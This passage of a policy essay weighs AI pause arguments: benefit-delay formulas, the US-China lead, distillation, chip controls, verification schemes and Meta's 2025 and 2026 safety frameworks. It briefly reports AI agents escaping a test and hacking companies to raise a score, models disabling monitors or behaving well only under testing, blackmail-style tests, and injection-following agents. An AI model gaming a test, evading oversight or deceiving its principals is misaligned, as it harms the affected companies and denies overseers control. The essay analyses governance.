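Still, Amodei's percentage is a guess about business value, and it shows little about problems that current models can't solve. Nobody knows what treatment to design for Alzheimer's disease, so a model that generates better ideas might bring one forward by years, and delaying that model could delay the treatment by just as long. The harm also grows with the length of the pause. Amodei had in mind an extra year or two, while the 2025 superintelligence statement called for a ban with no end date. Andreessen's argument is much stronger against that ban than against a 90-day wait.

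A disaster would delay the benefits too. Leaving aside the people it killed directly, a pause brings the benefits forward on average if

cut in the chance of disaster × years of progress a disaster would cost > length of the pause in years

Suppose a disaster would set AI back by 20 years, because governments banned it or the public refused to use it. A six-month pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the setback would be only two years, the pause would have to lower the chance by 25 points, which is a lot to expect. If the pause lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, the setback would have to be at least 500 years to justify the pause on these grounds.

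Gene therapy gives some idea of how long such setbacks last. In September 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. American regulators halted the university's trials, and the field lost much of its funding and enthusiasm. Regulators did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017. Gelsinger's death doesn't explain all of those 18 years, since the early methods had serious technical faults, but a few more months of care in 1999 would have been a short delay by comparison.

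Human extinction would permanently end the benefits of AI, and whether a delay to reduce that risk is worthwhile depends on whose lives count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if future generations matter as much as people alive today, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counted only people who already exist. They will all die anyway without some great advance in medicine, so he compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition and found that even a high chance of catastrophe could be worth accepting. This case for speed is far more careful than Andreessen's, but under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best course was to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying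 it.

Andreessen rules out that pause because he doesn't believe in the danger. In his June essay he wrote that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. For anyone who puts the risk at zero, as Huang also does, any delay is pure loss. But AI can do harm without coming alive. OpenAI's agents hacked two companies while trying to get a better score on a test.

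## Would a pause give China the lead?

Andreessen does worry that China will dominate AI. In the June 2023 essay in which he compared AI to a toaster, he called this the technology's single greatest risk, because China's government wants to use AI to control its population. He proposed Ronald Reagan's strategy towards the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose."

Eric Schmidt had made a similar argument two months earlier. He opposed the six-month pause because it would "simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. He instead wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails, according to the South China Morning Post.

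Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and spy agencies. He thinks people who want a pause are out of touch with reality and are in effect asking for America's adversaries to win, according to Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026). But he added that if there were no adversaries, he would be strongly in favour of pausing the technology completely. Karp thinks there may be a reason to pause, which Huang and LeCun reject, but he thinks China makes pausing impossible.

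In July 2024, Zuckerberg defended open models against people who wanted American labs to keep their models closed so that China couldn't get them. He argued that this wouldn't work, because China is good at espionage and a model can fit on a thumb drive. That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta answered that one outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Two months later Alexandr Wang, then still at Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI war".

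Huang told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then softened this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind" the US. Unlike the other executives, he wants to sell AI chips to China.

As an argument against a pause, all this comes down to four claims:

1. China would carry on while American companies paused.
2. The American lead is short enough for a pause to erase it.
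3. Losing the lead would be worse than the danger the pause reduces.
4. Nobody could check an agreement under which both countries slowed down.

### How far behind is China?

In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared American and Chinese models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since 2023, the best Chinese models had taken an average of 7 months to match the best American ones, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That same month, Demis Hassabis put the gap at about 6 months, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*.

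These figures are almost a year old, and they compare only released models. American labs now keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so their real lead may be longer. Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a model that its developer has tuned to do well on them. And if AI progress has sped up since the summer, as Amodei believes, a seven-month lead now means a much larger difference in ability than it did in 2024.

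Schmidt's claim about 2023 looks too strong in hindsight. In May 2024 he put the American lead at two or three years. If that was right, a six-month pause would have used up at most a quarter of it. Epoch's estimate is much lower, but its average gap is still longer than six months.

A seven-month lead does rule out some proposals. A ban with no end date, like the one in the 2025 superintelligence statement, would give China the lead within a year or so if only American companies observed it, but a 90-day delay would not.

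### How much of China's progress is copying?

Chinese companies are close behind partly because they learn from American models through distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and isn't itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competitors. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

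People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters in November that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told the same reporters that it was one factor among several. In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which is certainly an industrial scale. But only about 150,000 of those exchanges came from DeepSeek, the best known of the three, and that seems too few to account for most of what its models can do.

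If the leader pauses, a follower that does its own research continues at full speed, but one that depends on copying the leader eventually has nothing new to copy.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the leader is seven months ahead and pauses for three. Then

lead left = lead before − length of pause × share of its speed the follower keeps

| How much of the follower's progress depends on copying | Share of speed it keeps | Lead left after three months | Pause that would erase the lead |
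|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half | 50% | 5.5 months | 14 months |
| Three quarters | 25% | 6.25 months | 28 months |

The lower two rows probably make the leader's position look better than it would be. A follower seven months behind can keep copying the models the leader has already released, so a pause wouldn't slow it much until it had nearly caught up. Overtaking is hard for a follower that relies on copying, though, so there is little danger that a three-month pause would put it in front.

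Even in the top row, where the follower copies nothing, the leader is four months ahead when it starts again. But if each new generation of models delayed the leader by three months and the follower never waited, the follower would be two months ahead after the third delay. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also recur with each new generation, though it would slow a lab less than a full stop because staff could keep working with the older model.

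### Spending a lead on safety

Amodei calls China the "toughest dilemma" of a slowdown. In his September essay he accepted most of the executives' argument. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as agreeing with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Amodei thinks projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. He fears that even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

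Unlike Karp, he concludes that if the lead makes it safe to slow down, American companies can slow down by up to the length of that lead. He had made the same argument in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, where he imagined that the United States had a two-year lead and might spend six months of it making its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, he said, there would be no good options, because America would have to worry about both unsafe Chinese systems and China dominating it.

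This is a good reply to anyone who treats every delay as a defeat. If a lead can never be used to allow a delay, it matters only at the end of the race, and nobody has said where that end is. But the two-year lead Amodei described in February 2025 was hypothetical, and Epoch later measured the actual lead at about seven months. Using the same proportion of that lead would allow a delay of less than eight weeks.

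In *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, compared scenarios by how much extra time each would provide. A strong international agreement might provide about ten years. The US government acting without one might gain one to three years, and a single leading company willing to use up its lead would have one to nine months.

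A single company's lead over its rivals is usually shorter than the country's lead over China. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that pauses for three months may still be ahead of China but behind two of its American rivals. The American labs can use the country's seven-month lead only if they slow down together. Zuckerberg's plan, in which each lab sets its own pace, would leave most of that time unused.

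Theft could also wipe out the lead overnight. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to protect against the most capable states. If Chinese spies can take a model on a thumb drive, as Zuckerberg feared, a lab that goes faster gives them a better model to steal. A lab that spends two months securing its weights might well end up further ahead of China than one that spends those months on training. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for delaying its next model.

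### What China has said

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay within days as "fearmongering". An editorial in the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

Chinese officials had plenty of reasons to object to Amodei's position. He had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) noted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) write that the official replies were overwhelmingly about how Americans talk about China and barely touched on the pace of AI. They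 argue that if somebody combines a technology policy with an attack on the Communist Party, the party will respond to the attack.

Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism among Chinese technologists and policy experts, though not outright rejection. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential policy experts told them privately that they were increasingly worried about the risks of frontier AI and interested in slowing its development as one response. Chinese experts have limited power to turn such worries into policy, but the worries are hard to reconcile with the claim that China would never stop.

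Some Chinese engineers feel the same pressure that American ones describe. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level chip code at DeepSeek and expects AI to do this as well as he does within a year. Even if he slacked off, he wrote, other companies would build their models and end his career, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone, and that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control it.

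The United States and China have reached small agreements on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi said that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In January 2025 China's vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless they are sure of the brakes. In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in his November essay. A hotline does not slow AI development, but learning about the other side's accidents helps each country understand what the other fears.

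### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to these chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. In a paper on the state of the race in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

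Export controls complement a slowdown. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back, and holding China back would give American labs more time to be careful. In December 2025, Trump instead said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The following month, Amodei compared selling China AI chips to giving North Korea nuclear weapons.

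Huang thinks the controls have failed. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since they began, and that Chinese chipmakers had grown stronger as a result. Nvidia wants those customers back, but his point about Chinese chipmakers is reasonable. Even so, an executive who thinks the race with China is too important for a three-month pause ought to be very reluctant to sell China faster chips.

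The controls give Washington leverage in seeking a deal with China, but using them to keep China behind makes a deal harder to reach. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Amodei's plan comes close to requiring this, since it would tighten the controls while American labs use up the lead that the controls protect. Goldstein and Salib would have Washington use the threat of throttling to get a deal in which both sides slow down. The threat would work only if China believed that Washington would ease off once China had agreed, and few politicians in Washington would find that easy to promise.

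### Could anyone check an agreement?

Wang, Hendrycks and Schmidt rejected a moratorium in their strategy paper partly because neither side could verify that the other had stopped. Researchers have worked on this problem for several years, and most of their proposals focus on chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and only a few factories can make them, so such a project is much easier to find than a few people writing code.

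Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors could use this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google language model:

1. The two governments keep a register of every advanced chip and where it is.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training, a short code that would change if the model did.
3. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and saved copies of the model.
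4. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the record matches.

Inspectors wouldn't need to check many chips. If a secret project used 10% of the registered chips and inspectors examined 50 chosen at random, the chance of missing it would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But these checks wouldn't cover chips that were never registered. Export controls make that problem worse because they push China to build its own chip industry, whose output foreigners can't easily count.

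Other methods don't need cooperation. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, lists several, including satellite images, monitoring of electricity use, customs records and whistleblowers. A large data centre draws as much power as a city and is difficult to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent approaches that together could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI. These rely on security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as inspectors and whistleblowers. The paper also warns that engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of the equipment.

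So the claim that nobody could check an agreement is roughly true today, but that may change. In July, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked Washington to support this kind of work before anyone needs it.

Some rules would be much harder to check than others. Inspectors can see a data centre but not a better algorithm, which might let a small cluster do what once needed a large one. Checking Amodei's limit on using new models to build the next ones would require knowing how staff use a model inside the company. He proposes embedded evaluators for American labs. The Cold War provides a precedent for similar access between rival countries, although it is hard to imagine American evaluators at DeepSeek. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside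 one in Utah.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. A country could likewise secretly break an AI agreement based on trust alone.

An agreement doesn't have to catch cheating immediately. If America were seven months ahead and took three months to notice that China had secretly gone back to full speed, it would still be four months ahead, the same as after a three-month pause. A country with a lead can accept slower inspections than one level with its rival, which is another reason to negotiate while the lead exists.

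### Losing the race or losing control

Some evidence supports Amodei's fear that Chinese labs would be less careful. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. But American agents escaped in July 2026 and hacked two companies.

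Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei doesn't do enough to show that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. A country could lead in solving mathematics problems and be behind in factories, drones or cyber defence. Even with high benchmark scores, it may lack the minerals, components and trained crews that drones need. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might frighten China into acting before it was too late, for example against Taiwan. He also finds it odd that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but, when discussing China, assumes AI will obey whichever government owns it.

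That last objection is the most serious. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how many American policymakers treat the contest as zero-sum, on the theory that whoever reaches human-level AI first will win. But getting there first would give a government decisive power only if it could control the AI.

Both dangers can be real, and then the choice depends on their sizes. A pause is worthwhile on these grounds if

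cut in the chance of losing control × harm of losing control > rise in the chance of a Chinese lead × harm of a Chinese lead

If a pause cut the chance of losing control of AI by 2 percentage points but raised the chance of a Chinese lead by 10, it would be worthwhile only if losing control were more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. People who equate losing control with human extinction will probably think it is, but those who expect a recoverable disaster won't. A pause short enough to preserve most of the US lead might raise the chance of a Chinese lead by closer to 1 point, which would make the pause easy to justify.

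How each country should respond to the other also depends on what it fears. If both mainly fear losing the race, each would rank racing alone as the best outcome, followed by both slowing down, both racing, and slowing down alone. If both mainly fear losing control of AI, each would rank both slowing down above racing alone, with the other two outcomes unchanged.

| | Both fear losing the race more | Both fear losing control more |
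|---|---|---|
| **The other country slows down** | Keep going (4 beats 3) | Slow down (4 beats 3) |
| **The other country keeps going** | Keep going (2 beats 1) | Keep going (2 beats 1) |

The situation on the left is the prisoner's dilemma again. Each country keeps going whatever the other does, so an agreement will last only if breaking it brings some punishment. Game theorists call the situation on the right a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but who will chase a hare if they doubt the others. In this case neither country wants to cheat, and each keeps going only because it expects the other to, so reliable inspections would be enough to let both slow down. A country that feared losing control even more might slow down alone, if it thought two countries racing recklessly were more dangerous than one.

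In public, the US and Chinese governments both talk as though they were in the left column. Trump has called the worry about AI a hoax, and China's foreign ministry used much the same language about Amodei. Karp, who would stop AI development completely if there were no adversaries, is in the bottom row of the right column.

In January, Amodei and Hassabis were open to slowing down if Chinese companies agreed, according to eWeek. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in early December, a week after calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, Amodei said he would support one if it were verifiable and included China. He put the chances of this at "very low" but thought "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). The United States would risk little by trying, since no American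 company would have to stop until China had let inspectors in.

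## What did Meta's safety framework say about stopping development, and what does it say now?

A company can stop its own work without China's agreement, or anybody else's. In May 2024 Meta promised to stop development in one extreme case, when it and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

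Under the voluntary commitments, each signatory agreed to decide which severe risks were intolerable, publish thresholds for them, and explain what it would do if a model crossed one. It could lower the risk with mitigations such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users, or limiting access. Each signatory promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risk below the threshold.

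This is a conditional unilateral pause. Mistral signed too, though its chief executive now says the company won't slow down. The two positions are compatible, since a company can refuse to slow down in general and still give up one unacceptable model. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can meet the commitment by setting them very high.

### The framework of February 2025

The signatories agreed to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February, a week before the summit opened. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta (2025) started from the harm and worked back to the model:

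1. Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as unskilled people obtaining known biological weapons. An outcome belongs on the list only if there is a plausible route to it, the harm would be devastating, and the damage would be immediate or beyond repair. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about with existing tools.
2. For each outcome, experts write threat scenarios that describe an essential part of the route. In one of them, a small group with little skill learns to carry out complex biological work.
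3. The experts list the abilities a model would need to make the scenario possible, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry.
4. Meta tests the model for those abilities. If it has all of them, Meta runs further tests to find out whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario.
5. Meta assigns the model to one of three risk levels.

Meta could release a model at the moderate level, which meant the model gave no significant help with any scenario. A model at the high level helped significantly but didn't make a scenario possible, and Meta would keep it in-house while trying to bring the risk down to moderate. The instruction for the critical level was "Stop development". A model reached that level if it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk in the setting where it planned to deploy the model.

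Whether the framework required Meta to stop development depended almost entirely on the word "uniquely". Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as an essential controlling factor, without which the scenario would not occur. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a critique by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes it as unclear whether a model would count if another model, or a few human experts, could do the same thing. Read literally, the definition would exempt the second company to build an equally dangerous model, because criminals could use the first company's. Meta was behind the leaders at the time, so its models would seldom have met the definition.

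The Center for AI Policy also objected that the stricter levels applied only to a model with all the enabling abilities, so one that helped with a single important step could fall outside them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, called the commitment "very high-level" and the threshold for cyberattacks very high. The second complaint is fair, because in the first cyber scenario a model had to break by itself into a fully patched corporate network with the best available protection. Most companies have weaker defences, so a less capable model could do a lot of damage before Meta's policy required a stop.

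### How the stop was supposed to work

Meta would pause development as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario that could lead to catastrophe. Its staff would then try to reduce the risk to moderate, while experts looked for other obstacles that could keep the scenario from ending in catastrophe.

Suppose a group could design a pathogen with the model's help but could not grow enough of it. Meta would add growing the pathogen to its framework as a new scenario and test the model again. The model might then drop to the high level, and work on it could resume. If the experts found no further obstacle for the group, Meta would not resume development until it had found adequate mitigations.

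The advantage of this procedure is that the company loses weeks to a false alarm instead of a whole model. But it also let Meta rewrite the policy without outside approval while dealing with the very case it had written the policy for.

Only a small number of experts could have access to a model while it was at the critical level. Meta would also protect the model against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". This qualifier applied only to the security measures, so Meta could have cited cost as a reason for not fully protecting its most dangerous model, but not as a reason to continue training. The high level, though less severe, required protection against theft without this qualifier.

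Such promises were common in the industry. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published safety policies, and eight of them, including Meta's and Nvidia's, had conditions for halting development. Nvidia's chief executive now wants companies to develop AI as fast as they can.

### The rewrite of April 2026

Meta replaced the policy on 7 April 2026 with a second version under a new name, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. According to the change log at the end, the instruction for the critical threshold changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the instruction for the high threshold changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

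Meta made a matching cut in the introduction. In 2025, it wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk, it would stop development and carry out the measures in its table. The 2026 version of that sentence keeps the measures but no longer mentions stopping development. The new introduction also leaves out the Seoul commitments, which Meta cited in the first line of the old one.

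The next day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "more rigorous" and did not mention the change from "Stop". The change log lists the change but gives no reason.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| What makes a model critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | The 2025 test, or further development could substantially contribute to a scenario |
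| What Meta does then | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations", if risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| Who has access to a critical model | A small number of experts | Whoever the heightened access controls allow |
| What makes a model high | It gives significant help with a scenario | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| What Meta does then | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations" that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
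| What "net new" compares with | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

Meta's claim of greater rigour is true of many of the changes. The company made it easier for a model to reach the upper levels, but less clear what happens when one reaches the top level.

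### A lower bar for danger

Under the new main test, a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in that outcome. Several models can be material factors at once, so Meta can no longer use a rival's equally dangerous model as an excuse. This answers the first of the Center for AI Policy's questions. Meta also changed "would" to "could", so it has to act on a possibility.

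A second change deals with harm before release. In 2025, Meta judged whether a model was critical by the setting where it planned to deploy the model. Now a model can also be critical because continuing to develop it is dangerous. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta's examples are theft of the model's weights, use by Meta's own staff, and actions the model takes by itself. On this point, Meta's written policy goes further than LeCun's or Huang's rule about faulty products.

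Meta also added loss of control, which the 2025 framework didn't cover. Meta defines this as a situation where people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system.

The new part concerns two abilities that Meta doesn't want to lose:

- The ability to judge a model's safety before deployment. Meta could lose it if AI development sped up so much that new behaviour appeared faster than staff could test for it. It could also lose it if models behaved well in tests and differently afterwards.
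- The ability to monitor a model in operation. A model could disable the monitoring system, or learn to look obedient while doing something else.

Testing has two stages. A model reaches the first checkpoint if, for example, it can reliably finish software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Meta then gives it harder tasks, such as the research work of one of its own senior engineers. Meta also checks whether AI progress in general has sped up. One sign is that models max out new benchmarks within six months of publication. These tests address a concern close to the one about automated research in "Pacing the Frontier", which Meta's chief scientist and its director of alignment signed three months later.

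The July breach at OpenAI does not fit neatly into these categories. Meta lists losing the ability to contain an AI among "emerging" problems, which it wants to study before setting thresholds. So a model's tendency to break out of a test environment has no threshold of its own, though the cyber tests might catch the skills it would need. Meta wrote this three months before OpenAI disclosed the breach and now has good reason to revisit it.

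The cyber scenarios also became easier to meet in one respect, because the network a model must break into now needs only the security typical of its kind. But Meta added a requirement that the attack cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which makes the scenarios harder to meet.

Meta's first cyber test is quite sensitive. It gives the model simple hacking puzzles and up to ten attempts at each. A model with less than a 75% chance of success in every category of puzzle counts as moderate or lower. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

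chance of at least one success in ten attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model that solves a puzzle on only 13% of attempts reaches 75% by this measure. Meta then provisionally rates the model high and does not deploy it until the company has run more realistic tests.

### Compared with what?

The new definition of "net new" affects how the whole policy works over time. A company can measure a model's danger against a fixed point in the past, or against whatever is already available. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, warns that a fixed baseline can handicap a careful company if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards, while a moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep".

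A hypothetical example shows how creep works. Suppose a company holds back any model that raises a terrorist group's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and each new model adds 4 points to that chance. If the company compares each model only with the previous one, it will release all of them, and after five releases the group's chance will have risen by 20 points. It would hold back the third model if it compared each one with a world without such models, because by then the increase would be 12 points.

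Under Meta's 2025 definition, an outcome was no longer net new once any company's AI made it possible, so Meta could have dropped it from the list. The outcome stays on the list under the 2026 definition because Meta now compares against a world without general-purpose AI.

But Meta didn't apply the change consistently. One way it measures danger is an uplift study, which compares people attempting a task with the model to a control group attempting it without the model. In the 2026 glossary, the control group still has "existing AI models". An outcome can therefore stay on Meta's list because no one could achieve it without AI, while an uplift study measures only what a new model adds to existing ones.

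### Acceptable levels

According to the table in its April 2026 framework, Meta may deploy a critical model only after it has put in place and validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It may develop one if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase it doesn't define in the framework's glossary.

In the much firmer text below the table, Meta writes that it will continue developing a critical model only if its risk assessments are complete and safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. On the most natural reading, the table is loosely worded and "acceptable" also means moderate or lower. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta's first report on a model under the new rules, supports this reading because it uses "acceptable levels" for the risk that remains after mitigation.

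An executive reading quickly could instead conclude that Meta meant different things by the two conditions, because they appear in the same table cell but are worded differently. On that reading, development has a looser standard than deployment, and the Chief AI Officer decides how loose. Meta could remove the doubt by repeating the phrase "moderate or lower" in the second sentence.

Meta also dropped the step-by-step procedure for pausing. Under the 2025 framework, if a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, work on it had to stop while Meta investigated. Now the restriction on development starts once Meta has assessed the model as critical, and the rule for that level doesn't require a halt on suspicion. This could matter a lot, because a difficult assessment might take weeks and a model can improve considerably in that time.

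The current framework also loosens the limits on access. It replaces the restriction to a small number of experts with "heightened access controls", whose strictness the two responsible executives oversee. It keeps the qualifier about what is commercially practicable.

### How safe is moderate?

Both conditions depend on what Meta accepts as moderate or lower risk after mitigation. In 2025 it gave no numbers, saying the science of testing wasn't good enough. It now gives some illustrative numbers, which is an improvement because outsiders can dispute them, but the numbers are low.

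Meta would require a model to refuse, or answer safely, at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a test made up of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. When users try to trick the model, the minimum falls to 40%. If a model lets through 20% of dangerous requests at random, someone who asks ten different questions has an 89% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Refusals aren't actually random, and one harmful answer isn't enough to make a weapon. Meta's models have also scored well above the minimum, with 97.7% reported in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). But a future model would only have to meet the minimum, and Meta says only that it may raise it for more capable models.

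The illustrative limits for loss of control are similarly lenient. Once a model passes the first checkpoint, it should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. It may behave harmfully in at most 50% of cases in a test that gives an agent the chance to act against the people it works for, for example by blackmail. In the comparison Meta published in July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 0% on this test.

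Meta's assessment also requires evidence from other tests. But if Meta applied these limits as written, a model could be rated moderate and still misbehave fairly often.

### Who decides

The 2025 framework left the final decision to an unnamed leadership team. The new version gives responsibility to Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang and Director of Alignment and Risk Summer Yue. They assign each model its risk level, and either can demand more tests or mitigations.

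Naming them makes it easier to hold someone accountable. But Wang supervises Yue and must approve deployments, so he would probably prevail if they disagreed. His success also depends largely on how quickly Meta's models improve, yet under the framework he judges whether a model is too dangerous to improve further.

Meta's employees can report violations confidentially, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation, but their reports ultimately go to Wang and Yue as well as to internal governance staff. The board of directors has general oversight. The independent directors who approve the safety criteria for releases are a useful check, but the decision to continue training comes before that approval.

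Meta could also pause development of a critical model, or fail to, without the public knowing. It promises a public safety report for each frontier model it releases, but it would not have to publish anything about a model that it judged critical during training and never released. It does plan to assess the risks of models it uses internally and to give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate".

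### Two invented models

Suppose Meta trains Model A, which helps people make a known biological weapon. Without AI, a small unskilled group would have a 5% chance of succeeding. The chance would be 18% with a rival's model that is already on sale, and 20% with Model A.

Under the 2025 framework, Meta could not rate Model A critical, because the group might well succeed without this particular model. The rating would be high if Meta considered the model's help significant. But the gain measured in an uplift study would be only 2 points if the control group used the rival's model, and Meta might then rate Model A moderate and release it. Meta's engineers could keep training the model under either rating.

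The 2026 framework is stricter with Model A. The model adds 15 points compared with a world without AI, enough to make it a material factor. Meta would rate it high and would have to make it refuse such requests reliably before deploying it. Training could continue unless the development itself was dangerous. If spies could easily steal the weights, for example, Meta ought to rate Model A critical and pause further development until it had fixed its security. The 2025 framework would not have required that pause. But if Meta relied only on the uplift study in the framework's glossary, it would again find a gain of 2 points and might again rate the model moderate.

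Model B is worse. It is the only system that can design a pathogen far more dangerous than any in nature, and determined users get past every safeguard Meta tries.

Under its 2025 framework, Meta would have paused work on Model B immediately. If its experts had found another obstacle for an attacker, such as the difficulty of producing the pathogen, they could have added it to the framework and perhaps lowered Model B's risk rating to high. Otherwise, development would have stayed paused until somebody invented a safeguard that worked.

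Model B is also critical under the 2026 framework, which keeps the old test as the second way of reaching that level. The text allows further development only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. No safeguard does that for Model B, so development has to stop. Only someone relying on the table alone could justify continuing, by arguing that an undeployed model in a well-guarded laboratory presents an acceptable risk.

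Both versions give Meta another way to keep a model off the critical level, because the old test applies to the risk "in the proposed deployment context", and Meta proposes the context. Suppose Meta had planned to release Model B with open weights, then decided to offer it only through its own servers. That would be a good way to reduce the risk if the model's safeguards worked under those conditions. Model B's safeguards fail there too, but Meta could still propose to deploy it only to its own staff. Under the 2025 rules, that might have been enough to take Model B off the critical level. The 2026 rules make this harder, because Meta must also consider whether developing the model is dangerous.

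### Does a conditional pause survive?

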